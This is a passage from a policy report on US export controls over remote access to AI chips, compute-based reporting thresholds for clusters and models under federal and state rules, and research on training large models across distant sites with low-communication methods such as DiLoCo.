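Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alongside the five countries. It describes a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS and the other firms name only the five countries in their summaries.

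The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows that the UAE was already on the list of countries to which exports of advanced chips needed a licence under the October 2023 rules. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule restores the earlier requirements for the groups of countries on that list. Exports to the UAE would therefore need a licence even if the rule never mentioned the country, and BIS had no reason to include it among countries that face the requirement for the first time. The exception for preapproved entities may be new. An exporter should assume that a shipment to the UAE needs a licence unless every party to the shipment qualifies for that exception.

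### Deadlines

Three periods run from 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect:

| Period | Ends | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 December 2026 | Companies may complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 60 days | 19 January 2027 | Anyone may send BIS comments (the sixtieth day is a public holiday) |
| 90 days | 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold may obtain a licence to continue |

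An operator must have the licence by the end of the 90-day period, not just have applied for it, and BIS controls how long a decision takes. An operator without a licence will "face future export restrictions", a vague phrase that could mean anything from a warning to losing access to American chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify. For example, a data centre might have signed a contract in October 2026 but started the service in December, or it might have been renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company in November and want to increase the number to 2,000.

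### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

Most of the early criticism comes from law firms that advise chip sellers and data centres, so it represents one side's interests. It is still worth taking seriously because it rests largely on BIS's earlier statements.

The most basic objection is about legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology. A company that rents a chip remotely receives none of these. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had itself advised that providing computing power was outside its regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress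 to regulate remote access.

BIS's best argument is that the licence is for the chip, not for the service. Export rules have long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and a rule against exporting a chip for a particular use is a normal use of that power. The argument is convincing when an exporter ships 1,000 new H100s to a data centre that the exporter knows will rent them to a Chinese company. It is less convincing for the Thai data centre with chips from 2025, where the only change is who sends instructions over the internet. If a court ever narrows the rule, it seems most likely to do so for cases like the Thai one.

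Lawyers have been more annoyed by BIS's claim that section 744.23(a)(3) always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies. If it did, suppliers may have been breaking the law since 2023. BIS now tells those in violation to report themselves. The toaster article treats this as a retroactive ban. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable".

The record only partly supports BIS's reading of the words "for an entity". Those words had been in the regulations since October 2023, and in guidance of 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies with headquarters in restricted countries needed a licence. But in the same guidance, BIS told genuine data centre operators who were otherwise complying with the regulations that they did not have to stop what they were already doing. A year earlier, according to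 Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS had described supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That description would have been odd if such supply already needed a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user. A company that relied on these statements has a fair complaint, even if BIS's reading is a possible one.

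WilmerHale also sees a split inside the government. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is not how an agency normally describes its own regulation.

### Reporting under the repealed programme

The November rule also ended a programme under which data centre companies would have told BIS about their plans in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the programme in October 2024 for data centres in specified countries. A "validated end user" is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so exporters can ship to it without getting a licence each time.

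The AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), split this programme in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a universal validated end user, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could build data centres around the world under a single approval. A national validated end user could build them only in specified places and up to a specified size. Both kinds of user had to report to BIS.

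The conditions for universal users, which CustomsMobile, an online copy of the regulations, still showed in August 2026, included two that are relevant to clusters:

- The company had to notify BIS 60 days before using the approval to move chips from one country to another, and before building or installing data centres in a country that it had not already told BIS about.
- A company from the allied group could not place more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power, in aggregate TPP, outside that group.

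The second condition would have required a company to keep a worldwide count of its chips, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. Together with the 60-day notice, this count would have let BIS follow the growth of large American cloud companies abroad, regardless of their customers. Section 744.24 depends on who the customers are, so BIS gets no notice of a new overseas site that has no customers from a restricted country. The monthly reports partly fill this gap, but only for exempt shipments to the five countries.

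The Diffusion Rule also had an exception for small orders, which let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That limit was more than twice the new threshold, but it applied to chips delivered in a year rather than computing power supplied to restricted companies, so the November rule is not simply a stricter version of the exception. BIS removed the exception at the same time as the control on model weights and the validated end-user programme for data centres.

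None of this would have created a register of clusters in the United States, nor does the November rule. BIS describes the new control as covering data centres "wherever located", but selling chips to a data centre in Texas is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Some host countries are going further at home. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

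## Combining cluster triggers with model triggers

A cluster threshold is a rate of computation and a model threshold is a total, so the length of a training run connects them. Someone who knows a cluster's peak capacity can estimate how long a developer would need to train a reportable model on it. Officials could also estimate a cluster's size from the size and dates of a training run, which would let them check one kind of report against the other.

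### From capacity to training time

The formula is:

training compute = peak capacity × utilisation × seconds

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. They ignore utilisation for simplicity. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

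The times below also assume 40 per cent utilization, which is plausible for a large, well-run job, though no law sets a figure. They would be a third longer at 30 per cent and a fifth shorter at 50 per cent.

| Peak capacity at 16 bits (operations per second) | H100s needed | Training compute | Time at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1,010,000 | 10²⁶ | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁰ (threshold in the 2023 order) | 101,000 | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
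| 5 × 10¹⁹ | 50,500 | 10²⁶ | 58 days |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 10²⁶ | 289 days |
| 7.5 × 10¹⁷ (12 million TPP) | 758 | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| 7.5 × 10¹⁷ (12 million TPP) | 758 | 10²⁵ | 386 days |

The 29-day result suggests that the drafters of the 2023 order chose the two thresholds to match. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a model just large enough to require reporting in about a month, a practical length for a training run. The drafters did not publish their reasoning, so this is an inference.

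Two months is also a practical length for a training run. The owner of a cluster of 50,500 H100s would not have had to report it if its capacity was measured at 16 bits, although a developer could have trained a reportable model on it in 58 days. The cluster threshold therefore missed a good deal of hardware that could reach 10²⁶ operations, but not quickly.

Training a 10²⁶-operation model on a cluster with a tenth of the threshold capacity takes more than nine months. A developer could do this, but few would want to. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so comparable runs would be about three times as large by the time this one finished. Training such a model becomes unattractive somewhere between half and a tenth of the threshold, and the risk of missing one by leaving the cluster uncounted becomes small.

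The largest sites now far exceed the capacity threshold. The Stargate site in Abilene had about ten times the threshold capacity at 16-bit precision by November 2026. If its buildings can work as one cluster, a developer could cross the model threshold there in three days.

The November 2026 rule concerns much smaller amounts. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A Chinese company that rented this much could train a model using 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks without the data centre needing a licence under section 744.24. It would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore low enough to keep such a customer from training the largest models, but it still allows the customer to train useful ones.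 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. With 12 million, training would have taken about 2.7 times as long.

At 8 bits, the same H100s would need half as long. A model takes roughly the same number of operations to train at either precision, so a model threshold avoids most of the dispute over precision that affects the cluster threshold.

### The model-level triggers

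Three states have passed laws that impose duties on developers of large models. As lawyers and reporters describe them, none of these duties requires anyone to report a cluster.

| Measure | Compute or revenue test | Who reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order, October 2023 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to | Revoked in January 2025 |
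| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers of such models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers of such models; the larger ones must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed; duties similar to California's | Large AI developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

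The order's biological threshold was a thousand times lower than its general one, presumably because a specialised model might need far less training to help someone design a pathogen. About 100 H100s could reach 10²³ operations in a month at 40 per cent utilisation. A cluster rule aimed at 100,000 chips would not cover a cluster that small, so only the model trigger could require a report of such a run.

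The order's wording may not have achieved this. The Federal Register text applies the duty to dual-use foundation models, and a model that learns only from DNA sequences might be too narrowly trained or too small to count as one. However, the order also told the Secretary of Commerce to require compliance for "any model" over the interim thresholds, so the drafters probably meant to include such models.

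California's law was the first of the three to take effect. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, assess those risks and publish reports on their models, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents.

New York adopted the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test, so fewer companies have the heavier duties. This spares small firms, but a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors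 and little revenue could train one of the world's largest models and still not count as large.

Such a laboratory would still have some duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, shows that every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and regularly summarize the risks from internal use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report, describes the act as applying to large frontier developers, but only these additional duties are limited to them. The guide also notes that revenue includes that of affiliates, so a company whose parent earns billions cannot be assessed as small.

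New York counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For a main training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the law applies if later training adds 14 per cent, but not if it adds 1 per cent. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, partly because developers repeat later training many times. Later training also usually used only around 1 per cent as much computing power as the main run, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more computing power into later training. New York's method now seems better, although it requires more careful records.

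The Paypers reports that the Illinois law has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits, but it doesn't mention a compute or revenue test, which makes the two laws harder to compare. Illinois likely has a test similar to California's, though a developer should check the statute before relying on that.

### Whom each trigger binds, and when

Suppose a property company owns a data hall, a cloud company fills it with 110,000 H100s, and a developer rents all of them. A cluster rule applies to the cloud company, and perhaps to the developer as its tenant, while a model rule applies only to the developer. The property company doesn't have to report under either rule.

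Suppose the cloud company installs the chips in June 2027, and the developer trains a model on them using 10²⁶ operations from 1 to 27 September, then releases it in New York in December. If the 2024 BIS proposal had become law, the cloud company would have told BIS about the planned cluster in its 15 January notice, seven and a half months before training began. The developer would have reported the planned training run in its 15 April notice if it had settled its plans by then.

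Under the RAISE Act, the developer's basic report is due by the model's release in December, eleven months after the cloud company's notice. Some duties can apply earlier, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. A large developer's summaries of internal risks may also reach the state before release. Even so, New York officials would probably get most of their information after training has finished.

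### Reports on foreign cloud customers

The United States twice tried to combine hardware and model rules through cloud providers. A provider knows how much hardware a customer rents, even if it cannot see what the customer does with it. Heim and Koessler consider this an advantage of compute thresholds because a provider can verify a developer's use of computing power without learning the developer's technical secrets.

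One attempt to combine the two triggers began with the 2023 order's reporting duty for American cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's definition. Requiring both made this duty much narrower than if either threshold had been enough, as in the domestic reporting duties. If a foreign developer had trained a 10²⁶-operation model in 58 days on 50,500 H100s, its provider would have had nothing to report, because the cluster's 16-bit capacity was below the order's threshold.

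In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed the order with a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule left out the cluster test and set no numerical threshold for models. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later and wrote that they might include the amount of compute used to pre-train a model. The order's interim test would probably have applied until then, but it ended when the order did.

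A provider would have had to report when it knew of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a model of this kind. "Knowledge" had much the same broad meaning as in export law. The proposal gives four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines.
- An American provider invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits, which it has reason to believe the company will use to train such a model.
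- An American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, but changes during training give it reason to think the model will meet the technical conditions after all.
- An American company trains a large model for a foreign client in a building that belongs to someone else. The company doing the training reports, and the building's owner does not.

The provider would have had 15 days to report. If the customer had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. A provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that refused to comply.

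Each report would have named the customer and its ultimate owners, and given payment details, internet addresses, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. It would also have given the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. BIS did not ask for the cluster's capacity, but could have estimated it from the operations and dates. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 58 days would need a peak capacity of about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

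This part of the order rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has much heavier penalties than the Defense Production Act. BIS could have imposed a civil penalty of up to the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The penalty on a $100 million rental contract could therefore have reached $200 million. The maximum fine for ignoring a BIS industry survey is $10,000. Wilful violations of the order could have led to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

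The proposal would not have required providers to report American customers, however large their models. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies also did not count as American providers, so a customer in Singapore that rented from a provider's Singapore subsidiary would have been outside the rule unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024, but no final version is known. The revocation of the 2023 order removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The proposal would also have required providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but that part rests mainly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. BIS could therefore finalize the identity checks without reviving the AI reports.

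### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried a different combination in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers and also duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) uses the federal order's thresholds for a cluster but does not require the machines to be in a single data centre.

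The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator had to:

- find out who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the cluster;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request;
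- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The California State Assembly described these as "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking. They applied to both American and foreign customers, which made the bill broader than the federal proposal. But the operator did not have to report regularly to the state, so officials would have seen the records only if they asked.

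The bill did not explain how to decide whether a customer had rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Suppose a customer rents a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for 20 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, it can perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, which is too few to train a covered model. At peak, it can perform 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is enough. A careful operator would have used the higher figure, since collecting a customer's details costs little. But the maximum penalty for a first violation was $50,000, which might not have been enough to make other operators do the same.

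The cost test would also have weakened as computing power became cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation. If an H100 rented for less than about $1.43 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and the model would no longer be covered, although it would be just as capable.

Like the federal order's passage on foreign customers, the bill used both tests and so left out smaller clusters. An operator with 50,500 H100s would have had none of these duties, even if a customer spent two months training a covered model on them. The developer would still have had its own duties.

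### Four cases

The table uses the thresholds in the 2023 order, with capacity measured at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation.

| | Someone trains a model above 10²⁶ | Nobody trains a model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| **Cluster of at least 10²⁰ operations per second** | Both triggers: a developer uses 101,000 H100s for 30 days | Cluster trigger only: a cloud company runs finished models on 150,000 H100s |
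| **Smaller cluster** | Model trigger only: a developer uses 50,500 H100s for 60 days | Neither trigger: a developer uses 10,100 H100s for 100 days |

Where only the cluster trigger applies, the government learns about hardware that could train a very large model but is being used for something else. Such a report may be useless for years and then become important when the owner changes its plans. The state laws cover only the left-hand column, and they treat both cases there alike because they do not require information about the hardware.

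The developer in the bottom right-hand cell reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the model threshold. That is a large model by most standards. DeepSeek's V3, which rivalled leading American models on many tests, also belongs in this cell, since 2,048 H800s would need almost four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Falling below both thresholds is therefore no assurance that a model is weak. (The biological threshold moves some small models out of this cell, but only those that learn mainly from biological sequences.)

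### Whether model rules are enough

If the government wants to know about dangerous models, asking developers seems more direct than asking who owns the hardware. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models need further scrutiny, because it is easy to calculate, roughly tracks a model's capabilities, and can be estimated before training. By contrast, they describe the cluster threshold as a rule about "mere possession" of hardware that may never train a model.

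Cluster reports also look redundant because companies that develop models own most of the largest clusters. In June 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI owned 20 of the 23 American sites above the 16-bit threshold. Under a model rule, the government would get most of the information about these companies' largest projects anyway.

The argument that cluster reports give officials earlier notice is convincing when the alternative is a state law. Building a cluster usually takes many months, while a training run takes 29 days on a cluster at the threshold and three days on a site ten times as large. A report due at release can arrive long after officials might have wanted to ask questions. Cluster reports have less of an advantage over a federal rule like the 2024 proposal, under which developers would also have reported training planned for the next six months. But a developer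 can change those plans quickly and might not file its next notice for three months.

Cluster reports would also let officials check what developers tell them. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough to train twelve models using 10²⁶ operations each. If the owner has reported such a cluster but nobody has reported a model, officials have a reason to ask how the cluster has been used, though the explanation may be innocent.

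This check works best when a cloud company reports the cluster and a different company reports the model, because both would have to make the same mistake, or tell the same lie, for wrong figures to agree. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it supplies both figures, so officials would need independent evidence, such as electricity records or satellite images.

They could also use developers' reports to look for unreported clusters. If a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ operations that lasted 30 days, it probably needed a peak capacity of about 10²⁰ operations per second. If no owner has reported a cluster of that size, either someone has failed to report one or the developer spread the work across smaller clusters.

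## Training one model across several sites

Developers spread training over several sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity at one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Developers also use several sites for resilience, because a fault anywhere in one enormous cluster can hold up the whole run. But separate sites have to exchange data, and the cluster definitions are based on the assumption that slow links make this impractical. To make it practical, engineers have built much faster links between sites and found training methods that send much less data over them.

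### How much data the copies exchange

In ordinary training, the groups of chips average their corrections at every step. Otherwise, their copies of the model would become increasingly different, and corrections calculated for one copy would fit the others less well.

Each weight has one correction, so an exchange is about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion weights (also called parameters) at 16 bits each, that is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it once takes 4 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and about 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, ignoring the extra data that network protocols add. If the calculations for one step take 5 seconds and the chips wait for every exchange to finish, they are busy 56 per cent of the time on the faster link and 0.3 per cent of the time on the slower one.

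Real software does somewhat better because it can send the corrections for one layer of the model while the chips are still calculating those for another. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for a model with 405 billion weights and steps of 26 seconds. Ordinary training needed about 127 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips busy half the time, and 324 Gbit/s for 95 per cent of the time.

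### Exchanging less often

Most low-communication methods for language models build on Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". The researchers adapted an older technique for training a shared model on many separate devices. It works in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, on its own data.
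3. Each group calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The groups average these movements and use the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every group starts the next round from the updated weights.

For example, a weight might start a round at 1.00 and finish at 1.10 in one group and 1.04 in another. The average change is 0.07, so plain averaging would start the next round at 1.07. DiLoCo adds momentum, which moves a weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Adding momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

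The main experiment used a model with 150 million weights, eight groups and one exchange every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing power, while communicating 500 times less. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

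Adding groups helped much less. Training with 64 groups used eight times as much computing power as training with eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. The models were also tiny, with at most 400 million weights.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the groups still exchange the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), a second DeepMind paper, makes three changes. The groups exchange the model in parts, one after another. They keep training while a part is in transit and merge the result when it arrives. They also compress each number they send to four bits.

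In the 100-billion-weight example at 1 Gbit/s, 500 steps take about 42 minutes and an uncompressed exchange takes 27, so chips that stop during the exchange are busy 61 per cent of the time. Compressing the data to four bits shortens the exchange to under seven minutes and raises the busy share to 86 per cent. If the groups keep training during the transfer, they hardly need to wait at all.

The researchers tested the full method on a model with a billion weights, using two groups that exchanged each part every 100 steps. After 250 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the model's loss, another measure of prediction error, was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The groups had exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. Less frequent exchanges accounted for a factor of 100 and compression for a factor of four.

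In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, the new method needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. The new method's requirement did not rise with model size because a larger model takes longer to calculate each step, which leaves more time to transfer data.

The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion weights by continuing to compute during each exchange but sending the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one choice of settings and about 500 with another. Sending the model in parts therefore seems to keep training stable, as well as lowering peak traffic.

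### What extra groups cost in quality

Charles and colleagues provide the best evidence on how quality changes with model size and number of groups. They trained models with up to 10 billion weights, with the groups exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with ordinary training's. A minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

| Weights in the model | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
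|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so a penalty of 1.1 per cent matters. On the curve that the researchers fitted to ordinary training, it is equivalent to making the model about 11 per cent smaller. They trained larger models on proportionally more data, so this corresponds to losing roughly a fifth of the training compute. A developer might accept that if the alternative were to leave a distant site unused.

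With eight groups, DiLoCo looks worse in these results than in the 2023 experiment, where it beat ordinary training. The later comparison is fairer because Charles and colleagues tuned both methods separately, for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, whereas the 2023 researchers tuned only the new averaging step and kept the usual training settings. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo with a single group, which saves no communication, slightly outperformed ordinary training at every model size. The extra averaging step is apparently useful in itself, which helps explain how DiLoCo with two groups can beat ordinary training.

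The penalty clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion weights, but the evidence for larger models is thinner. With four groups, the penalty rose slightly between 4 and 10 billion weights. The researchers had predicted the settings for those two models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, so better settings might have removed the increase.

### Failures and mixed hardware

In the methods described so far, one slow or broken group can delay all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version, developed by Google researchers, that addresses this by letting each group work at its own pace. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready. It waits briefly for slower groups, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A group that fails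 drops out and catches up later.

The researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that a chip failed somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even with software that could carry on without the failed machines, did useful work 58 per cent of the time. Eight independent groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time. The resulting models, with 5 billion weights, had almost identical average scores on text tests, 69.7 for ordinary training and 69.8 for the new method. (The million chips existed only in the simulation, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand.)

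This design also lets developers combine equipment that would not normally work together. In one test, eight groups ran on two types of Google chip. The slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers then added further variation. In another test, the system started with four groups and temporarily grew to 16 when spare chips became available. That cut training time by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

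Training split across eight groups matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights, but splitting it across 16 groups did slightly worse. With simulated failures, the average text score of a 2-billion-weight model fell from 55.4 with eight groups to 53.9 with 16. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper expects larger models and more training data to reduce this gap. Compression to four bits per number raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, but compression to two bits raised it by 32 per cent.

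### A 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet

Google's experiments relied partly on simulated networks and failures. In *Covenant-72B*, a group of independent developers (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, could join, and a blockchain system paid contributors for useful work. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20.

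The participants exchanged data every 30 steps and compressed it far more heavily than Google had. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, along with their positions, and used two bits for each number's value. It kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round's changes. This method, called error feedback, is probably why two bits were enough here when they failed in Google's test.

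In a standard test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, scoring 75.9 per cent against 80.4 on one test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models' data and training methods differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest standard for a model finished in 2026. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster, so the effect of spreading the work on the model's performance is unknown.

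The developers report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, was about 82 per cent, for a model with only 10 billion weights.

Covenant's figure of 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. At the stated compression, each participant's update would be about 2 gigabytes and take over two minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 19 others would take about ten minutes. The speeds may have been meant in megabytes per second, which would be eight times faster and roughly fit the 70 seconds. If so, the run needed a connection of about 4 Gbit/s, still far slower than the links inside a data centre.

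Lidin and colleagues call the run the largest collaborative training run spread around the world. In June 2025 Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, covered an earlier attempt at a model of this size, with about 100 billion weights, that used a related method called DiLoCoX. Clark thought such work was substantially narrowing the gap with centralised training and could eventually change who can train large models.

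### Joining 23 sites with fast fibre

A company with billions of dollars to spend can pay for a fast connection between sites. Sevilla and Troynikov estimated what it would take to run ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data at every step, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. They placed each site near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them.

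Their imagined model has 72 trillion weights. Training it in 100 days would take about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. They wanted each exchange to add no more than 5 per cent to that, or about a quarter of a second, and there were two delays to fit in:

- **Distance:** Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 4,800 kilometres adds 24 milliseconds.
- **Volume:** The corrections amount to about 1.15 million gigabits at 16 bits each. At 6 million Gbit/s, sending them takes about 190 milliseconds.

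The total is about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer.

A link of 6 million Gbit/s would be 30 times as fast as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. According to the study, laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million. The data centre buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the buildings alone.

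The study's weakest assumption is probably its batch size. It extrapolates from smaller experiments that developers could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens per step, whereas DeepSeek's V3 used at most 63 million. If the largest useful batch were half as big, the steps would be half as long, and the links would need to be about twice as fast to stay within the 5 per cent limit. Doubling the speed would add only about $150 million, because most of the fibre cost is for digging. The conclusion would therefore still hold if the batch size were too high by a factor of two. It might not hold if the batch size were too high by a factor of ten, because the delay from distance alone would then reach the 5 per cent limit.

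Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to avoid training across several sites if they can. More links mean more points of failure, and a network across many states needs permits in each one. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. They expect companies to make individual sites as large as the power supply allows, and to combine several sites once they want more than about 10 gigawatts.

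### What large developers have said

Large developers already train across more than one building, although they publish few details. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Google used several data centres for its first Gemini model, but it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. Sevilla and Troynikov write that Google divided each training batch for Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. They also mention a test in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

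Microsoft has described plans for a network, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, that would support large training runs across several regions. Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. He took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across several of them. The spending is good evidence of intent, but it does not prove that a particular model was trained this way, because fibre also carries ordinary cloud traffic.

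None of these accounts gives enough detail to show whether a leading developer has trained a complete frontier model across distant sites. The evidence is strongest for training across neighbouring buildings, which is also the easiest case because short links are cheap and add almost no delay.

### The distance to the frontier

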